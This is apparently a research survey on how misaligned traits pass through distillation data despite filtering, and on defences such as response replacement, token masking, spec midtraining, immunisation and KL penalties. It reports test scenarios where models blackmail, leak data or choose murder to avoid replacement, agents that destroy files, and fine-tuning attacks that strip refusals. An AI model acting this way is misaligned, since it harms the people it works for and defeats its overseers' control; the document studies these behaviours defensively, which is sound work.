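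### Filtering and the inherited Gemini traits

Filtering, which means deleting the responses that show the trait and training on the rest, can fail to stop the student from learning the trait. When Anthropic described subliminal learning, it warned that filtering might not remove a signal that has no visible meaning. Filtering also fails on ordinary prose, even though some of the responses show the trait plainly enough for a filter to detect.

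Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a post from June 2026, examines three traits that Gemini has after SFT:

- **Date confusion.** When asked to summarise documents dated 2026, the model doubts that it is really 2026.
- **Blackmail.** In a deliberately contrived test, an agent that handles email learns of an affair and can use it as leverage.
- **Negative emotion.** A user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and another model rates the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

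To find where the traits came from, the team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that showed none of these traits. Only the source of the responses changed between runs. One student trained on the original responses, which two other open models had written. Others trained on new responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

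The student of Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion and engaged in blackmail, while the student trained on Olmo's data largely did neither. Students of Kimi and GLM also scored roughly in line with their teachers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's own prompts with Olmo's, and it hardly depended on which model answered them.

Lower capability doesn't fully explain why the student trained on Olmo's data blackmailed least often. A less capable student might miss the opportunity for blackmail, and this student did notice it slightly less often. But even when it noticed, it was the least likely of the students to go through with blackmail.

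The team had started with seven possible reasons why a filter might fail:

1. Mild examples of the trait get past the filter, and the student generalises from them to stronger forms.
2. The trait passes through unrelated data, as in subliminal learning.
3. Some of the data teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it takes on what it read about Gemini in pretraining.
4. The remaining responses still fit an assistant that has the trait, so the student becomes that kind of assistant.
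5. The prompts don't cover the tested situation, and the student falls back on habits from pretraining.
6. The prompts themselves push a model toward the trait, whoever answers them.
7. Pretraining has already fixed the trait, and any SFT data would bring it out.

For date confusion and blackmail, changing only the responses changed the trait, which counts against explanations based on the prompts or on pretraining alone. Google DeepMind also doubts that the student simply adopts a Gemini identity, since the three traits would then have changed together. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) later supported this doubt. Conmy trained a Qwen model on responses from Google's Gemma, then repeated the training after removing every response that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The second student no longer identified as Gemma, but it expressed just as much negative emotion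 as the first.

The case against subliminal learning is weaker. The team argues that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initialisations, which would block the kind of transfer that Cloud and colleagues' theorem describes. But traits can pass between models through prose, for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. The remaining explanations are mild examples, an inferred assistant character, or some less understood kind of transfer, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

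### Deleting responses or replacing them

The team then mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses in one training set. When the mixture was random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, while blackmail appeared at a smaller share. Next, the team selected prompts by content, finding that about 7% had a response that mentioned a date and about 5% had one that involved roleplay.

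Training the student on Olmo's responses to the date prompts and Gemini's responses to all other prompts removed date confusion. Using Gemini's responses for only the date prompts, and Olmo's for the rest, was enough to cause it. The same pattern held for the roleplay prompts and blackmail. However, deleting either set of prompts and keeping Gemini's responses to the rest changed almost nothing.

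A plausible reason is that deletion leaves the student with no example of how to act in those situations, so it extrapolates from the teacher's other responses. A replacement gives it a different example to follow. This means a developer can't judge a subset's importance by deleting it and retraining, which is a standard way to trace a behaviour to its data.

Conmy reproduced the pattern with models that anyone can download. Gemma 4 blackmails in nearly every run of a similar test. Conmy had it answer 20,000 of the Olmo prompts and trained Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model, on the answers. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts left the rate at 26.2%, while replacing Gemma's answers to them with a small Qwen model's answers cut it to 8.7%. That is still above the Qwen model's own rate of 2%, so some of Gemma's tendency to blackmail still transferred.

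The result for censorship was starker. Qwen3.5-9B denies about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as Tiananmen. Conmy's student, a small Llama model, denied about 1% before training. After training on Qwen's answers to the Olmo prompts, it denied about 35%, even though a classifier had removed the only four responses, out of 20,000, on sensitive Chinese subjects. Adding 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest teacher lowered the rate to about 5%, and adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

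Stricter filtering reduced negative emotion only slightly. One pass of a judge model removed about 1,000 of 20,000 responses, and the student then scored 0.68 on the ten-point scale. Combining several passes removed twice as many responses but lowered the score only to 0.63, still higher than that of a student trained on a calmer Llama teacher. Nearly all of the extra deletions were borderline. Both scores are low, so the student inherited a mild version of Gemma's distress.

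Replacement works better than deletion in these experiments, but it requires a second teacher that lacks the trait and a good guess about which prompts matter. The link between roleplay and blackmail wasn't obvious in advance. Conmy compares such targeted fixes to whack-a-mole, since each one corrects a trait the developer already knows about. The student also learns the second teacher's skill on the replaced prompts. It loses little from this when the prompts are about roleplay and the skill is mathematics, but it loses a good deal when the trait shows mostly in the task the developer wants to teach.

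### When each example looks clean

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as commands that read or delete files. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model to delete things and had it write 400 plans for 60 tasks that didn't require deleting anything. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, such as "remove" or "clean". They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

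On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions instead of deletion, did so in 6.9%, so the training format explains part of the increase. In a more realistic version, where the agent could investigate before acting, 33.9% of the biased student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model.

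The student kept its general abilities. It scored 73.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 70.4% for the original model, and lost less than three points on a broad test of knowledge. It also mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete. But its default behavior when the instructions were unclear had changed, and a test of ordinary competence would have missed this problem.

Dang and colleagues then added a second model as an auditor. It caught all five destructive plans they tested it with, but found only one bad plan among 1,200 in the filtered data. Transfer did not fall (it averaged 41.8%, with large differences between runs). They suggest that the filter may have passed on information. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', and in one run only 22 of the 60 task prompts survived. Long and Paulo's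 elephant experiment shows that choosing what to leave out can be enough to instil a preference. In larger models, however, the filter kept most of the plans and the bias still transferred, so heavy selection can't be the whole explanation.

A similar problem is called phantom transfer. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) summarises the original work by Draganov and colleagues, who found that a bias can pass to a student from another model family even after every explicit reference to it is removed. None of the defences they applied to the data removed the bias reliably, even when the defender knew what it was.

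Jürß and Liò looked for a trace of the teacher's bias in the dataset as a whole. They turned each response into an embedding (a vector that represents its meaning), subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's response to the same prompt, and averaged the differences. Then they searched for the terms closest to that average. When they could compare against an unbiased copy of the teacher, at least one of the twenty closest terms was related to the true bias for 97% of biases, with false alarms in 7% of cases. Without that copy, the figures were 57% and 11%.

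The method usually identifies only the general subject of a bias, such as religion when the teacher favors Catholicism, and doesn't show whether the teacher is for or against that subject. Every response in these datasets came from a biased teacher, so bias would probably be harder to detect in a dataset where only some responses did. Still, the result suggests that phantom transfer depends at least partly on meaning, with too little in any single response to look suspicious. A developer could use such a test to reject a dataset, even if it doesn't identify which responses to remove.

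### Masking tokens

A developer can also keep every response and exclude individual tokens from the loss. The student still reads those tokens as context but doesn't learn to produce them. Schrodi and colleagues' divergence tokens are the natural candidates, since masking them removed the trait in number experiments. To find them, the developer has to compare what the teacher would write under several biases.

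The comparison is easy when the bias comes from a known system prompt, because the developer can swap the prompt, but much harder when the disposition came from the teacher's own training and nobody has a version of the teacher without it. Masking only the words that name the trait is not a substitute. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Jürß and Liò) found that a preference survived when the loss excluded its target token, because tokens with similar output vectors still carried it.

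Experiments on number sequences also can't measure how much skill the student loses through masking. Two teachers with different dispositions might diverge where a proof requires choosing a method, and a student that never trains on those points could miss some of the skill the developer wanted it to learn. A useful test would apply the mask to mathematics or code and measure both the trait and the student's accuracy.

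### Paraphrasing

If a disposition affects a teacher's choice of words, rewriting the text without changing its meaning might remove it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a disposition still passes to the student when the meaning of the text is fixed. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then trained a second copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

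Students of the teacher prompted to love dolphins named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no such prompt. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, although the owl result was not statistically significant. Blank and colleagues found similar transfer in Llama, where a preference for tigers passed through paraphrases of a public instruction dataset.

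In the more surprising experiment, a dolphin-loving teacher faithfully paraphrased statements that dolphins are vicious or ugly, and its students still named the dolphin 18.1 points more often. The increase for eagles in the same kind of test was 12.8 points. The negative content alone had little effect, since students of the neutral teacher did not like dolphins or eagles any less. Paraphrasing is a mechanical task, and Gisler and colleagues note that asking the model for its opinion might counteract the preference more strongly.

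In these experiments, the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases, so the results show that a developer can't make a teacher safe by giving it fixed content to express. They don't measure how well it works to have a neutral model rewrite the biased teacher's text, which is a different defence because the neutral model would choose the final words. A developer could also reword the prompts. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found less transfer when the student's prompts were paraphrases of those the teacher had answered.

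### A teacher from another model family

If transfer depends on shared weights, choosing a teacher from another family should prevent it. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Each model wrote 40,000 number sequences under a biased prompt. Each student scored the sequences for their preference gap, then trained on the 10,000 with the highest scores, which should favour transfer. The table shows what percentage of answers after training were malicious and what percentage named the owl.

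| Teacher | Malicious: Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student | Owl: Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Comparing different teachers of the same student is a fairer measure of the protection than comparing different students. Qwen students gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time with a Qwen teacher and at most 0.4% of the time with either of the others. In the owl results, too, a student always named the owl most often when it shared a model with its teacher. The drop from 45.2% with a Qwen student to 0.4% with a Llama student is a poor measure, because Llama students hardly became malicious even when their teacher was also Llama.

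The size of the preference gap before training doesn't explain the difference. In five of the six cross-family owl runs, the selected numbers had a larger average gap for the student than the numbers from its own model did. Some of these students drifted toward the owl early in training, but the drift did not last. Sustained drift seems to depend on features of the model that the initial gap doesn't capture.

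This protection doesn't apply to prose. In Conmy's experiments, negative emotion passed from Gemma to Qwen, blackmail from Gemma to Nemotron, and censorship from Qwen to Llama. The censorship result is the clearest, because almost none of the responses were about sensitive Chinese subjects even before filtering. But Gemma's blackmail did not pass to a Qwen base model at all.

Dang and colleagues also report transfer between model families, but their evidence for it is weaker. Qwen students of the deletion-prone Llama teacher chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials, against 16.2% for the original Qwen. The three training runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one student was much less destructive than the original. They ran controls only with Llama students, where the format alone added almost six points, so some of the nine-point increase in Qwen could be an effect of distillation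 in general. In a smaller test with shell commands, Qwen students picked up Llama's habit of using one particular command (45%, up from 0% before training), again without a Qwen control.

Using a teacher from a different model family thus helps against signals that only a closely related model can pick up, which seem to be the main signals in random numbers. But prose also carries habits of tone, framing and judgement that any capable model can learn. The new teacher will also have its own dispositions, so the developer needs to test it before relying on it.

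### Training on the student's own samples

Every method so far uses text that some teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores them. For a response $y$ that the student samples, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

which is the KL divergence from student to teacher. It falls when the student writes tokens that the teacher considers likely. Since no teacher text enters the training data, one might expect less of the teacher's disposition to come with it.

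*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found more transfer than with ordinary SFT. The teachers were models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad responses, such as harmful medical advice. The students started from the original models and trained on 240 harmless prompts with several responses to each. For the two methods that use teacher-written text, a judge model removed anything that looked misaligned. The table gives the average percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned.

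| Model | Teacher | SFT on teacher's text | Matching teacher's full distribution on its text | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

A student could get worse in this way if it occasionally wrote a misaligned response and the teacher's scores reinforced it. Askin and colleagues tested this by filtering the student's responses before each update, which removed 15 to 20% of them but made almost no difference. The teacher's preferences also affect its scores for harmless text, and the student learns from those scores at every token. In SFT, the student learns only from the tokens the teacher sampled.

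The source of the text has a separate effect on skill. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), training on stored student samples gave better accuracy than on-policy training for 14 of 17 pairs of teacher and student, by as much as 13.6%, and was up to 11.4 times faster. But using stored samples doesn't stop the disposition from transferring. Askin and colleagues had the original, aligned student write all the responses in advance, then trained the student to match the misaligned teacher's distribution on them. About as much misalignment transferred as with the teacher's own text.

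The choice of prompts mattered more. With Llama, Askin and colleagues replaced the general prompts with 7,500 mathematics problems and measured misalignment on medical and sports questions. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. SFT students reached 57.6% with the general prompts but 25.6% with mathematics, even though the mathematics set had over six times as many responses. On-policy students fell from 67.2% to 24.5%. The teacher probably has fewer chances to express its disposition when it answers narrow technical prompts. This is encouraging for a developer who wants only a technical skill, but the students trained on mathematics still gave misaligned answers almost four times as often as the original model, which is far from safe.

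Using correct solutions that the teacher had not written did not solve the problem either. In a smaller run, students learned to match the misaligned teacher's probabilities on reference solutions to 2,000 mathematics problems. They still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions. A developer who has reference solutions can avoid this by training the student on them directly, without a teacher, but then the student learns only what the solutions contain.

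In the reverse experiment, Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students to match an aligned teacher's distribution on the same kind of harmful responses that had misaligned them. Misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen. When a student learns from a teacher's probabilities, the effect depends heavily on the teacher, so a reviewer who reads only the text can approve harmless responses that spread misalignment and reject harmful ones that would have helped remove it.

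## Strengthening the student's own dispositions before imitation

If a developer first trained firm dispositions into the student, it might learn mathematics from a malicious teacher and stay harmless, however the data transmits the malice. The developer would then not have to find what is wrong with the data.

A disposition can be firm in two ways. It is persistent if it survives later training on unrelated material, such as Python exercises, and resistant if it survives training on data that pushes against it, such as reckless medical advice. A student of a bad teacher needs resistance, which persistence doesn't guarantee. Researchers call both "robust", so readers have to check what the later training data contained to tell which is meant.

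### Immunisation against harmful fine-tuning

Work on resistance in 2024 and 2025 was mostly about attackers. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can remove a model's refusals by mixing a few harmful examples into an ordinary dataset. Immunisation is extra safety training that the company does before the customer fine-tunes the model, without seeing the customer's data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods, Vaccine and Booster.

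Vaccine perturbs the model's activations. Let $h_l$ be the output of the attention module at layer $l$ on a safety example, which pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Let $g_l$ be the gradient of the safety loss with respect to $h_l$. Each training step adds the shift of size $\rho$ that raises this loss fastest,

$$\tilde{h}_l = h_l + \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$

and trains the model to refuse anyway. The assumption is that harmful fine-tuning would later shift the activations in a similar way.

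Booster simulates the attack on the weights. It computes the gradient $g_h$ of the loss on harmful examples, takes a small trial step that lowers this loss, and computes the gradient again at the new weights, which gives $\tilde{g}_h$. It then restores the original weights and updates them using

$$g_s + \lambda(g_h - \tilde{g}_h)$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient of the safety loss. The second term approximately penalises the drop in harmful loss that one harmful step achieves. Training therefore favours weights from which such steps make little progress.

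Tests of these methods do measure resistance, but the results are weak. Akram and colleagues immunised Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on poisoned data. Booster kept the highest refusal rate, 50%, but this was only five refusals out of ten test prompts, with one run per method. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both methods need careful tuning and can fail with poor settings.

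*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because it lets the attacker tune too. It ran a 40-trial search for each attack on each of 21 open models and kept the most harmful result that preserved most of the model's ability. Five of the models had defences from this family, though not Vaccine or Booster. Each model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack, and the paper concludes that current defences of this kind largely fail.

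These attacks are harsher than ordinary distillation, because a developer who distills a model isn't trying to break it. But developers try different training settings until the student learns well, and some of the settings that teach the skill best may also overcome the immunisation.

### Model spec midtraining

Immunisation makes certain changes to the model harder. A newer approach tries to influence what the model infers from its later training data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, a project of Anthropic and its fellows programme, add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning:

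1. Write a model spec, a document that describes how the model should behave and why.
2. Generate a varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train the pretrained model on these documents as ordinary text.
4. Fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes.

The documents explain the intended behaviour before the conversations demonstrate it. This helps because demonstrations usually fit more than one explanation. Li and colleagues used conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model, each on documents about one of the specs, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first model came to prefer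 affordable art and transport, while the second came to endorse more pro-American political positions.

A more realistic test used a spec about self-preservation that draws partly on Buddhist ideas of impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations. In the test, the model acted as a company's email agent, discovered it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking company data. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. Midtraining alone was also much less effective than the combination.

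Midtraining also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. In Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning alone did as well when there was enough data and it included reasoning.

Models trained on a spec containing only rules sometimes reinterpreted those rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, explaining the values behind the rules reduced the rate of this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it only to 12%.

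In distillation, a prepared student might likewise interpret a teacher's responses as coming from the disposition the developer wants. But Li and colleagues always fine-tuned on data that agreed with the spec, so their experiments test how well training on such data generalises, not whether dispositions persist or resist change.

Much the same applies to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own responses. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

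### Persistence under harmless training

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested persistence directly in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B released by Li and colleagues, one with alignment fine-tuning alone and one with midtraining before it. They trained both further on answers to generic questions, then measured how often the models chose murder or data theft in the email-agent scenarios.

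At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. Meanwhile, scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, went up. Each result comes from a single run, so the direction is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The generic answers may have carried the unwanted disposition themselves. Qwen wrote them, and since both versions trained on the same answers, it was presumably the original Qwen, which chose murder or data theft in 40 to 46% of runs. If so, training on them was distillation from a teacher with the unwanted disposition and nearly the same weights, which are good conditions for subliminal learning. Repeating the test with harmless answers from an aligned copy of Qwen would show how much of the loss came from the teacher.

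The timing of such data also matters. Training on Claude's 9,963 alignment examples cut Qwen's GPQA score from about 70% to 48%. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed in 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to generic prompts from the start, the model scored 69% on GPQA and misbehaved in only 4% of runs. When they added Qwen's answers after the alignment training, GPQA recovered just as well, but misbehaviour returned to over 40%.

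Answers by another Claude model to the same generic prompts did not restore GPQA performance, so the benefit depended on which model wrote the answers. Mixing in Qwen's own answers also helped the aligned behaviour persist through later harmless training, although the evidence is only suggestive.

Dispositions from pretraining may last longer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. When synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1% of the training text, the model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, down from 45% without them. The model kept most of this advantage through ordinary post-training. Further training on about 730 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions then hardly changed its misalignment rate.

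OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result with the same kind of documents. OpenAI trained one model on documents about aligned AIs and another on documents about misaligned AIs, both about the size of its o4-mini model. It then trained both extensively in mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. The first model was still slightly more aligned on the test scenarios of Tice and colleagues, which resemble the documents. On most of the conversation tests, and on average across the agent tests, the two models were about equally aligned. Some of the persistence that Tice and colleagues measured may therefore depend on how closely the test resembles the documents.

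### Resistance to harmful training

Tice and colleagues also tested resistance by fine-tuning each of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All the models became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity". The fine-tuned models also did much worse on the scenarios where scores had barely changed after Python training, so the disposition was persistent but not resistant.

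Strengthening a disposition might even make it less resistant to later training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes an experiment by Ji and colleagues (2024), who trained models on varying amounts of aligned data and then fine-tuned them on data of the opposite kind. Models trained on more aligned data behaved better at first but deteriorated faster. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and suggest that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, where it saw far more data. If they are right, adding more of the usual alignment examples is a poor way to prepare a student for a teacher with bad dispositions.

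Reinforcement learning has given the best result so far. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to realistic conversations that rewarded it for traits such as truthfulness and caution. They then fine-tuned both this model and a version from before any of the reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

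| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's own goals and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first two rows show that the prepared model still learned to give bad medical advice. The remaining rows show that learning this did much less damage elsewhere. This is close to what a developer would want from a student, since the model learned the narrow lesson without most of the broad disposition.

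However, the earlier version had missed all of the reinforcement learning, not only the 5% that rewarded good traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning on any subject might have the same effect. A fair comparison would fine-tune a model that had already received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. They had trained such a model for other experiments.

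The narrow lesson was also harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prepared student can learn a useful skill from a bad teacher. These studies don't test resistance to data that looks clean either, such as numbers generated by a malicious teacher. For emergent misalignment, Tice and colleagues still regard methods applied during fine-tuning, such as inoculation, as the best defences.

### The cost to later correction

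A student that resists a bad teacher may also resist the fine-tuning that developers use to correct their own mistakes. Suppose a developer immunises a model with refusals and later finds that it refuses ordinary questions about drug doses. The examples that would fix this look much like the ones the model has learned to resist, so the fault could be harder to remove.

One way to measure this cost is to strengthen a bad disposition and see how easily later training removes it. Tice and colleagues came close to doing this when they pretrained a model on documents about misaligned AIs. After ordinary post-training, it was less misaligned than a model trained without those documents. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the extra misalignment survived post-training. Strengthening a disposition late in pretraining could therefore preserve a developer's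 mistake as well as a good disposition.

For reinforcement learning, the available evidence comes from tests with prompts. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told their models to act as a harmful medical adviser, an ordinary model's average score fell by 0.25 and the prepared model's fell by 0.12. A prompt to act as a careful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09. The prepared model was harder to steer toward harm without being harder to steer toward care. This is a good sign, but its training had already rewarded careful advice, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to training that reverses something it had learned.

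A developer might avoid this problem by making openness to correction one of the dispositions it strengthens. Jagadeesh and colleagues included it among their traits, and Li and colleagues' spec encourages a model to accept being replaced. Both groups tested how their models answer or act in given situations, but finding out whether such a model is easier to correct would require giving it a fault and counting the examples needed to remove that fault, compared with a model that resists bad data equally well but lacks this trait.

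## Penalising drift from a reference model

During imitation training, a developer can also penalise the student for drifting from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the student from before that training. The developer adds a penalty to the loss whenever the student's output probabilities move away from the copy's. Because the reference lacks the teacher's dispositions, a student that stays close to it should lack them too. The penalty also makes the teacher's skill harder to learn, since the reference doesn't have that skill.

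### What the penalty does at one token

In the simplest version, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, q_\theta)$$

where $p_0$ is the reference's distribution over the next token and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the developer computes both terms on the teacher's responses. Averaged over what the teacher might write, the loss at one position is

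$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\log q(v) + \lambda\sum_v p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{q(v)}$$

with the sums running over every possible token $v$. Only the terms containing $\log q(v)$ depend on the student, and together they make

$$-\sum_v \left[p_T(v) + \lambda p_0(v)\right]\log q(v)$$

This is a cross-entropy whose weights add up to $1+\lambda$. It is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to those weights:

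$$q^*(v) = \frac{p_T(v) + \lambda p_0(v)}{1+\lambda}$$

The best student is thus a weighted average of the teacher and the reference. Suppose a trait makes the teacher choose a certain word 45% of the time, while the reference chooses it 5% of the time. The student then chooses it 25% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 13% with $\lambda = 4$. Suppose also that the teacher writes the correct next step of a proof 90% of the time and the reference does so 20% of the time. The student then writes it 55% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 34% with $\lambda = 4$. In both examples, the student moves half of the way from the reference to the teacher with $\lambda = 1$ and a fifth of the way with $\lambda = 4$, because the formula treats traits and skills the same way.

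A penalty that blocks the trait but not the skill therefore has to rely on something the formula leaves out. The formula gives the end point of training with a fixed $\lambda$, so changing $\lambda$ during training might help. The formula also assumes that the student's probabilities can change independently in each context. A real student uses the same parameters in every context, and the penalty may discourage some ways of fitting the data more than others. Finally, the developer can compute the penalty on different prompts from the ones that teach the skill, so that the student isn't trained to match both the teacher and the reference on the same tokens.

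The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also matters. Some implementations put the student first, as $\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$. The optimum is then no longer a simple average, and the penalty for favouring a token grows without limit as the reference's probability for that token approaches zero.

### Liminal training

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, rely on timing. Their method, liminal training, computes the penalty on the biased teacher's own responses, with the reference first. Training makes three passes (epochs) through the data. If $t$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the weight of the penalty is

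$$\lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & t \le 1/3 \\ \tfrac{3}{2}(1-t) & t > 1/3 \end{cases}$$

The penalty stays at full strength for the first epoch and then falls steadily to zero. The formula above implies that a student trained for long enough under this schedule would match the teacher exactly, so any lasting benefit has to come from the path training takes.

The penalty is stronger than you would expect from $\lambda = 1$ because Yanagisawa and colleagues compare the two models at a temperature of 2, which flattens both distributions, and multiply the result by 4 to keep the gradients at their usual scale. In the example with 5% and 45%, if there are only two possible tokens, the student would stop at about 18% instead of 25%.

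In the main experiment, a teacher model prompted to love a particular animal wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from GSM8K, a standard school mathematics set. Yanagisawa and colleagues discarded solutions that had wrong answers or mentioned the animal, and trained a student built on the same model on up to 1,024 of the rest. They measured the probability that the student would begin its answer to questions like "What is your favorite animal?" with the animal's name. The table shows the change in this probability from the untrained model, in percentage points, averaged over eight animals.

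| Student | Animal: ordinary SFT | Animal: liminal | Accuracy: ordinary SFT | Accuracy: liminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.07 | +0.03 | +28.7 | +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.03 | −0.11 | +14.9 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 | −0.14 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.86 | +0.32 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +13.32 | +4.14 | +23.9 | +25.4 |
| Average | +3.32 | +0.85 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

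On average, the students lost about three quarters of the animal preference and almost none of the gain in accuracy. This is much more selective than the formula allows. When the same teachers wrote number sequences, the average preference rose by 3.0 points with ordinary SFT and by 0.2 with liminal training.

Most of the 3.32-point average comes from Gemma, where the probability of naming the wolf rose from 3% to 57% with ordinary SFT and still reached 23% with liminal training. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average of about one point includes both a 15-point rise for the wolf and a fall of nearly 18 points for the dog. Liminal training reduced both changes to less than four points, so it seems to limit shifts in the student's preferences in either direction. Even solutions from a teacher with no favourite animal lowered the dog's probability by almost nine points in this model, so such comparisons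 need an unbiased control.

Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried constant penalties between 0.0001 and 10. As they relaxed a strong penalty, accuracy recovered before the animal preference grew. This may be partly due to how they measured each. If a student writes its most likely token, it can still choose a correct step that has only 55% probability, so diluting a skill may reduce accuracy only slightly, whereas diluting a trait directly lowers the probability used to measure it.

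Early penalties worked better than late ones. Applying the penalty at full strength for the first epoch and then dropping it did about as well as liminal training. Both gave a better trade-off than a constant penalty. Penalties that increased over time or applied only in the last epoch did worse. Stopping training early, without a penalty, did not prevent the preference from transferring.

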